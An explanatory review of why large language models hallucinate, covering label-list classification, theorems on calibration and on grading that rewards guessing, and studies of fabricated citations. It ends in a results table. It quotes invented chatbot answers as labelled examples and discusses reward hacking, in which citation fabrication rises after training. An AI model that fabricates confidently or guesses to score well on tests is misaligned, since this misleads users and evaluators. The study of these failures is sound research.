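# Fabrication and hallucination in large language models, and why they persist in structured classification

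## What it means for a language model to make something up

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on them. Much of what they produce is correct, but some of it describes things that do not exist, such as research papers nobody wrote or software packages nobody published. These false descriptions are worded as confidently as the rest. Researchers call this hallucination.

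Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and none of the chatbots answered "I don't know".

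In genomics, the abbreviation refers to the PanGenome Graph Builder, a program for representing the variation between many genomes in one graph, which Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues present in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024). Two of the invented expansions fit the letters. The answer about the fund included a stock exchange, even though no word in the fund's name begins with B.

### How a model produces text

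A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$\hat{p}(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

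Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate, and the vertical bar means "given".

In ChatGPT's answer about PGGB, once the text reads "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient", the usual pattern of abbreviations favours a word beginning with B, and "bandwidth" often appears near "Gaussian" in writing about statistics. This explanation is only an illustration, because Kalai and colleagues did not trace the answer inside GPT-5. Each word can be likely to follow the words before it even when the finished phrase names nothing, and no step in the loop checks the phrase against the world. Developers can add retrieval, which looks up outside material and puts it in the prompt, but the model then continues that longer text in the same way.

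The random draw is one reason an invented answer may change when someone repeats the question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, all of them wrong.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The network predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its connections to make the token that came next in the text more probable. The training text isn't labelled as true or false. As OpenAI points out, the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate.

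Pretraining yields a "base model", which is good at continuing text and not especially good at doing what a user wants. Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning they use pairs of instructions and suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Huang, Yu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce responses that this second model scores highly. For mathematics and code, developers can instead reward answers that a program has verified. The later stages reduce hallucination considerably and do not end it. (The statistical explanation is that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable and that most tests then reward guessing.)

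Fluent writing is therefore poor evidence that what it describes exists. Spelling and grammar follow regular patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a large model seldom gets them wrong. A particular person's birthday follows no such pattern, and a model whose training text didn't include it can still produce a correctly formatted date. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) notes that older language models often produced obvious nonsense, which made their hallucinations easier to spot.

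### The basic terms

Hallucination is the umbrella term for plausible output that is false or has no support in the input or the world. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a paragraph that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. A reader can detect this hallucination from the paragraph alone. This example and the next three are from Huang and colleagues.

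A fabrication is a hallucination that presents something nonexistent as real. For example, a model asked about the environmental impact of building the Eiffel Tower responded that the construction had wiped out the "Parisian tiger" and described the animal's role in the local ecosystem. There is no evidence that this animal existed.

A factual error is a false statement about the world, whether or not the thing it describes exists. "Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone" is a factual error that wrongly connects a real person to a real invention. The two terms overlap, since the claim about the Parisian tiger is also false. The difference affects how easily a reader can confirm the mistake. A reader can look up Edison and find the correct account, but a search for the tiger should turn up nothing, which is weaker evidence unless the reader knows that the source is complete.

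An instruction-following failure is output that breaks a stated requirement of the prompt, whether or not its content is true. When told to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, a model instead answered, correctly, that the capital is Paris. Huang and colleagues count such failures as hallucinations, but other researchers dispute this.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. It would have been a good response to the PGGB question. Models can abstain, though to very different degrees. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1%.

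Researchers use two pairs of terms for hallucinations, though not uniformly. The first pair is intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the material in the prompt. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine, but the model's summary states that the regulator rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination, in the older usage, adds something that the supplied material can neither confirm nor refute. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and gives the example of a model describing the collections of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

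The other distinction is between factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with the source the model received. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopted this distinction. A summary can be faithful to its source and still be false if the source is mistaken.

The choice of definition affects how many hallucinations are counted. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data ends in September 2023. When asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo, although the Paris games have already taken place. Under their definition, this is a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer is consistent with the training data. Under the umbrella definition above, it is both. Two benchmarks can therefore score the same answer differently, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align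 with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark's definition determines what it measures.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Many practical uses of language models involve structured classification, in which the model must assign each item a label or code from a defined set of permitted answers, called the label list. For example, a model might assign a billing code to each diagnosis at a hospital or a topic to each article in a newspaper archive.

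A prompt in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) is typical. It gives the model five news topics (business, entertainment, politics, sport and tech), numbers them 0 to 4 and asks for the most appropriate one for each article. Now suppose the article begins "The central bank raised interest rates by a quarter of a point on Thursday", and the instruction is to return the topic's name and nothing else. The right label is "business". The possible outputs include these:

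| Output | What it is |
|---|---|
| business | Correct label |
| tech | Valid but wrong label: on the list, but it does not fit the article |
| economy | Out-of-list label |
| business, because the article concerns interest rates | Correct label with an instruction-following failure |
| none of these | Abstention, here an unnecessary one |

"Economy" is a sensible description of the article, and another newspaper might have a section with that name, but a program that files articles under five other headings can't use it. Other labels outside the list may be outdated codes, codes from a different system, or inventions, and only the inventions are fabrications in the full sense. Comparing a label with the current list isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

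Even comparing a label with the list requires a rule for deciding when two labels match. *Enhancing LLM-Based Text Classification in Political Science* (2024) tested models on a well-known collection of 2,225 BBC articles from 2004 and 2005, which has the same five topics. The paper lists the collection's fifth topic as "tech" but describes the categories given to the models as including "technology". A person would recognize these as the same topic, but a program that requires an exact match will wrongly report an out-of-list label unless someone has specified that the words are equivalent.

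Unrequested explanations raise a similar problem. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) compared GPT-4 with three smaller open models, using a software tool to control the output format. All four still added explanations to some of their labels, in as many as 10% of cases for some of the open models. The researchers counted these answers as classification errors. That is defensible for a system that needs clean output, but the resulting error rate can include answers in which the model identified the right topic.

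Researchers often try to prevent such trouble by wording the instruction strictly. One prompt in *When Do LLMs Help With Node Classification?* (2025) asks for the category name "without any other words". The label lists in that study have between two and 40 entries, while medical coding systems have tens of thousands. Whatever its length, a list in the prompt is more text for the model to continue from. It makes the listed labels much more probable, but every other token still has some probability.

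Developers can remove that remaining probability with constrained decoding, which blocks at each step any token that would lead outside the allowed outputs. This rules out "Economy" but not "Tech", and if the list offers no way to abstain, the model must return some label even when none fits. Models can also do this without constrained decoding. *In a Few Words* (2025) cites an experiment in which Xu and colleagues removed the correct label from the options, and the models still tended to pick one of those left.

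### Checking existence against a register

Experts sometimes disagree about whether an answer is true. It is often easier to check whether something exists, provided that somebody keeps a register. Journals and library catalogues record publications, public package registries such as the Python Package Index list software that programmers can install, and the bodies that maintain medical codes publish the valid ones. A researcher can collect thousands of model outputs, look each one up automatically and count the names that are missing, which is why so much of the research concerns references, package names and codes.

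There is no master list of abbreviations, so nobody can use one to prove that "Perfect Guard Group Buy" has never been the name of anything. The claim about a fund on the New York Stock Exchange is easy to test against the exchange's listings.

Looking something up in a register gives only limited evidence of whether a model made it up. Registers have gaps, so an item with no record may still be real, such as an obscure book or a company's private software. A match shows only that the item exists. A real paper may have nothing to do with the claim it is cited for, and a real code may belong to a different disease. Registers also change, so the result depends on when the check was made. Fabrication rates measured on references or software packages may not hold for bookshops and birthdays, which researchers study less, partly because they are harder to check.

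Kalai and colleagues describe references as a prominent source of hallucinations, even though authors and publishers repeat publication details in many places, which should give a model plenty of chances to learn them. They suggest that the cause may be how a neural network represents this information, since a plain database of titles compiled from the same training text would be more reliable.

How often models invent things depends on the model, the task and how the rate is calculated. In the SimpleQA comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of all questions wrongly and o4-mini 75%. Among only the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 33%, and o4-mini did so on 99%. People call both measures a hallucination rate, and both are legitimate. The question is still relevant for newer models. On Artificial Analysis'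 *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall across several professional fields, the highest accuracy listed is 68%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which means the model abstained or answered wrongly on about a third of the questions.

The other question is why models still invent labels when given a fixed list. Alansari and Luqman write that hallucination is less frequent when a model selects from a few predefined options, as one would expect. But a model with the entire label list in its prompt already has the information it needs about which labels are permitted. Missing information, which can explain a wrong birthday, therefore cannot explain why a model answers "economy" when that label is not on the list.

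## Mathematical results on why trained models guess

A model that has never seen a person's birthday could answer "I don't know," but it often invents a date instead. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to pretraining and to the tests that developers use to compare models. Their argument appeared in an OpenAI preprint in September 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

### The "is it valid?" problem

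A program could be tested on whether it can tell valid statements from invalid ones. Half of the statements would be true and come from the same source as the model's training text, and the other half would be picked at random from all plausible falsehoods. This is an ordinary classification problem, and theorists have studied for decades when mistakes in such problems are unavoidable.

Anyone with access to a language model's probabilities can turn it into a classifier of valid and invalid statements, though developers don't build models for this purpose. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at one divided by the number of plausible errors. For a birthday given as a day and month, there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. If the model gives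 4 January a probability of 2%, the classifier accepts it.

Theorem 1 connects mistakes on this test to mistakes in generated text:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the classifier gets wrong.
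- $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid responses and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of plausible errors.
- $\delta$ is the calibration gap. Take all the responses above the threshold and add up the probability the model gives them. Then add up how often those same responses occur in the true distribution of text. $\delta$ is the difference between the two totals.

Suppose the classifier gets 30% of the test wrong and the calibration gap is 0.02. A birthday question has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the error rate is at least 2 × 0.30 − 2/364 − 0.02, or about 57%. Kalai and colleagues also prove a version with prompts, Theorem 2, which covers questions about many people. It gives the same figure here because every birthday question has two valid responses and 364 wrong ones.

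The factor of two comes from how the test is built. The 364 wrong dates share half the test, so each makes up 1/728 of it. The classifier accepts a wrong date only if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the error rate in generated text as to the error rate on the test. The classifier can also reject true statements. Suppose the ones it rejects account for 40% of real text, and so for 20% of the test. A calibrated model must then place about 40% of its own output at or below the 1/364 threshold. Nearly all of that output must be wrong dates, because there are only two valid responses and each can account for at most 1/364.

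An extreme case shows how tight the bound can be. A model that knows nothing about a birthday and never abstains might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. If the true text always gives the date, the classifier gets exactly half of the test wrong. The calibration gap is zero, so the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is 99.5%, close to the actual rate of 364/365, or 99.7%.

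The proof assumes error-free training text, which makes the result stronger, since a model trained on text containing falsehoods should do worse. The result depends much more on $\delta$ being small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the responses above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training would make that correction. Their preprint also reproduces a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The chart covers four-option multiple-choice questions, so it is only indirect evidence about sentences that a model composes itself.

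The inequality holds for any model, but it gives no useful lower bound on the error rate when $\delta$ is large. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but is badly calibrated. Later training can move a chatbot some way in that direction, so the theorem does not guarantee a minimum error rate for the finished chatbot.

### Facts that appear only once

The "is it valid?" test in Theorem 1 is hard for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues model these facts by assuming each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. For a person missing from the training data, the classifier can do no better than chance, so it gets half of the test wrong on average. Theorem 1 doubles this rate, so the model's error rate should be at least roughly the chance that a question concerns a fact it never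 saw.

Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, and Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook is 12%. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species are still unrecorded.

The equivalent for a language model is the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$: the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

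$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \delta \;-\; \frac{2}{m} \;-\; \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues summarize this as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The summary is fair only for very large datasets. With a billion examples and perfect calibration the floor is about 19%, but with a million it is below 8%, because the last term alone takes away 12 points.

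They also show that this lower bound on the error rate could hardly be higher, because a calibrated program that memorizes every answer it has seen, and picks at random when it answers about anyone else, has an error rate close to the singleton rate. Facts that recur throughout the training data, such as the capitals of countries, have a singleton rate near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

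The idea comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). They called facts that appear only once in the training data "monofacts" and used the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of these posts appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the posts of this kind that it generates. This earlier version left out prompts and abstention, which the newer theorem includes. Despite the title, Kalai and Vempala write that the result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, since later training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated.

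*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by Miao and Kearns (2025) tests this most directly. They took facts about films from IMDb and repeated some more than others to control the singleton rate, then trained very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. They also trained four small neural models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once.

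Miao and Kearns then tested the role of calibration by deliberately damaging it. In a T5 model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%, though the singleton rate stayed the same. The GPT-2 models hallucinated more when the repetition came late and 8–10% less when it came early, a timing effect the theory doesn't predict.

These results support the direction of the effects the theory predicts more than their size. Miao and Kearns report that the strength of each effect varied considerably between models and datasets, so they treat the bound as a qualitative guide. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the facts were artificially simple. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

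Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, tested much larger models. They could not count how often each fact appeared in the models' training data, so they used citation counts as a substitute, after checking that highly cited papers appear more often in two open training collections. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. The error rate, which counts both invented and missing names, was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones.

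This fits the idea that models are most likely to get rare facts wrong, but it complicates the explanation. The singleton argument is about information that is missing altogether. When Zhong and colleagues turned the task into multiple choice, they found that most failures on little-known papers were failures of recall, meaning that the models had some of the information but didn't produce it.

Frequency seems to matter even less in medical coding. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a clinical concept is and how often models hallucinate its code. The frequencies came from hospital discharge summaries, which may differ greatly from the models' training data, but the result is still some evidence against extending the singleton argument to codes.

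Theorists have also questioned the assumption, in Kalai and Vempala's original version, that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that a model in such a world could almost never state a new truth, and that in science some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. They calculate that if each plausible idea has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes such ideas should produce one hallucination per discovery. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and the models made more correct discoveries when more of the training facts appeared only once. Removing these singletons from the training data to reduce hallucination could therefore also reduce correct discoveries.

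The bound weakens as calibration gets worse, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under much the same assumptions, even an uncalibrated model will very probably hallucinate if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They also show that more training data alone doesn't remove the problem. A model can avoid hallucinating by only repeating what it has read, but few people would want to use it.

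### Errors from a poor model

Kalai and colleagues admit that the singleton argument doesn't explain invented references well, because publications are rarely singletons. Kalai and Vempala had already written that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about such facts. Both papers suggest that the cause is the model instead. A network may have far more parameters than there are articles, but Kalai and Vempala note that those parameters must also store many other kinds of information.

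*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives this explanation some mathematical support. Its main theorem shows that when a system must recognize facts using limited memory, the most efficient design gives some falsehoods the same high confidence as facts. In an experiment with a network that had one parameter for each of 15,145 facts, most falsehoods received low confidence, but a visible minority received confidence in the same range as the facts.

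A model can also be poor because it represents its input in an unhelpful way. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters. Both DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 had the information they needed, but R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

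This second kind of error is more relevant to label lists, since the prompt already contains the permitted labels. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument for why hallucinations that conflict with a supplied source must occur, since a system could check each output against the source and discard any that conflict. When a model produces a label outside the list, the fault must lie in how it uses the list or in what it learned to do with such instructions.

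### When the model has to choose

Theorem 4 covers what Kalai and colleagues call pure multiple choice, in which every question has exactly one right answer and the model can't abstain. (It is Theorem 3 in the preprint.) If each question has at least $C$ options,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the family of classifiers formed by combining any model of a given type with any threshold, and $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is the lowest error rate that any of them achieves on the "is it valid?" test. It measures how well this type of model could, at best, separate right answers from wrong ones.

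If even the best classifier gets 10% of the test wrong for the five news topics from the BBC collection, the model must choose a wrong topic at least 2 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 16% of the time. The formula can be illustrated with a model that gives the right topic 84% probability and each of the others 4%. If the threshold is picked at random between 0 and 1, the resulting classifier rejects the right topic 16% of the time and accepts any given wrong one 4% of the time. Right and wrong topics each make up half of the test, so the average error is 8% + 2% = 10%. The proof follows because some threshold must do at least as well as this average.

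Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with trigram models, an older type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The two words before the completion are "out of" in both cases, so the model can't tell the sentences apart, even with more training data. The best classifier therefore gets half of the test wrong, and with two options the bound is 2 × ½ × ½, a 50% error rate.

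This theorem has no calibration gap term, so it also applies to models after later training. When a model can't abstain, any uncertainty about the right label leads to wrong labels. If the model can't distinguish right from wrong labels at all, the bound rises to its maximum of $1 - 1/C$, the error rate of random guessing, which is 80% for five topics. The theorem doesn't cover articles that fit none of the topics.

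The theorem covers only errors where the model picks a valid but wrong label. It assumes that every answer is one of the $C$ options, as constrained decoding would ensure, so it can't be used to estimate how often an unconstrained model would return an invalid label such as "economy". $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is also very hard to measure for a large model, because it depends on the best possible settings of all the model's parameters.

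### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability $q$ of being right, a guess earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Even guessing a person's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, which makes guessing a dominant strategy in game theory terms.

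"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how this can distort a comparison. When Kalai and colleagues ran the test, o4-mini looked better because it answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But as in OpenAI's earlier comparison, o4-mini gave far more wrong answers, because it hardly ever abstained. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini moved slightly ahead, with 21.8% against 20.2%.

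Their proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining scores zero, answering pays only when $q - (1-q)L > 0$, that is, when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a 1-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a 3-point penalty above 75%, and a 9-point penalty above 90%. School exams have long penalized wrong answers, but earlier tests of language models mostly applied such penalties without telling the model.

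To see what this would change, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce hallucination on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using four leading models in February 2026. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The table gives the average score per question without and then with this check:

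| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers but lowered every model's score under ordinary scoring, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected it. When the rule was stated, the check improved every score. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

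The two columns don't test the same technique. When there was no penalty, the stated rule told the models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picked the better of two answers. Much of the effect also came from the penalty alone. When the researchers deducted a point for errors without mentioning it in the prompt, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule also had an effect, raising GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. The experiment changed only prompts and scoring, so it shows which techniques a benchmark would favour. Nobody trained a model on open rubrics to see whether it hallucinated less.

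Whether grading causes hallucination in finished models is a separate question. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and abstaining. That description of the mechanism is correct, but it doesn't rule out an effect from grading. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely, as the gap between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini suggests.

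Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect in twelve openly available versions of models from different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages to 56.7% after them. Naboulsi had predicted in advance that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, but this was wrong. Models that had simply learned to follow requests for citations could have produced the same results. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

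The incentive argument explains only part of the problem in classification. Right-or-wrong grading gives an unsure model a reason to return a listed label such as "tech", since it might be correct. An unlisted label such as "economy" scores zero under exact matching, the same as abstaining, so the grading gives the model no reason to return it.

### Is hallucination unavoidable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim that any language model a computer can run will hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. Their proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

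The proof numbers all the models, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and numbers all possible questions. It then defines a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question, and a small change to the construction makes each of them wrong about infinitely many. The same reasoning applied to a single model gives the paper's Theorem 3: for any computable model, there is a computable set of correct answers that it fails to match.

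The proof is sound, but its definition of hallucination is very broad. Any output that differs from the one correct output counts, including a mistake in arithmetic. The correct answers are also chosen so that the model gets them wrong, and nothing in the proof suggests that the answers to questions about birthdays or news topics are set this way. Xu and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply to systems that can consult outside knowledge, and that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

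OpenAI's preprint replies that a system can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could respond to "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and return "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful than a chatbot, so the dispute becomes how much a system can answer without making mistakes.

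Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, makes this trade-off precise for yes-or-no questions about whether a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic proves a given statement. Some statements are provable, some are refutable, and some are neither. Imamura shows that no program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one while always giving some response, even if it may abstain on all the rest. A program that always responds and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only.

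Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give another answer to Xu and colleagues, which is that infinitely many questions can still come up very rarely. There are infinitely many prompts longer than a billion characters, for example, but almost nobody will ever type one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes, even though infinitely many questions still cause one. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm. Their proof doesn't show that the amount of data needed is realistic.

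None of these impossibility results makes out-of-list labels unavoidable, because a label list is finite and any computer can check whether a label such as "economy" is on it. Someone could still construct a classification task on which every model sometimes picks the wrong topic.

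## Prompting experiments on academic references

These theorems don't give how often any particular model invents things. To measure that, researchers often ask a model for references on a topic and report the share missing from bibliographic databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Larger studies use programs that accept nearly matching titles, since a real reference may contain a typing error.

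In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then searched by hand for all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* (2023) reported that 31% of 610 references from ChatGPT were invented and only 20% were right in all six details the researchers checked. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o had invented 19.9% of 176 references on mental health.

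### Why the rates differ so much

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, report hallucination rates from 19.9% to 91.4% across experiments from 2023 to 2025. The experiments differed simultaneously in model, subject, prompt and definition of hallucination, so it is impossible to calculate exactly how much of the variation each factor explains. Comparisons within single studies show how much each factor can change the rate.

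The choice of model alone can account for a spread this wide. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same prompts in 40 fields of computer science and extracted about 332,000 references. The share they couldn't trace ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It also varied widely by field, averaging 29% across the models in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. GPT-4o's rate in the mental health study was 6% for major depression and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which is less widely known.

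The effect of the prompt is harder to isolate. The *GhostCite* prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and ruled out an empty answer, so a model that knew only six suitable papers had to invent the rest or disobey. GPT-5's fabrication rate under these conditions was 51%. The number requested made no consistent difference, but Xu, Qiu and colleagues didn't test a version of the prompt without these requirements.

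A model's fabrication rate also depends on how often it declines to answer. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated.

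The same study shows how much the hallucination rate depends on the definition. In 13.0% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a paper that the researchers couldn't find, and only 19.9% of its responses were correct in every bibliographic field. Its hallucination rate is therefore 13% if only the papers they couldn't find count, but 80% if every faulty or missing reference counts.

### The 2026 cross-model audit

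In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) varied several of these conditions in one experiment. It covered ten models and about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. For each topic, one prompt asked for the most important papers and another for recent advances, and Naser ran each prompt three times. The instructions asked for at least eight papers and told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed.

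The experiment yielded 69,557 references. A program scored each against three databases on a scale from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60% of the score and the authors and year for 20% each. Naser's main results treat anything below 80 as a hallucination. A second calculation lowers the cut-off to 65:

| Model | Hallucination rate, cut-off 80 | Hallucination rate, cut-off 65 |
|---|---|---|
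| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

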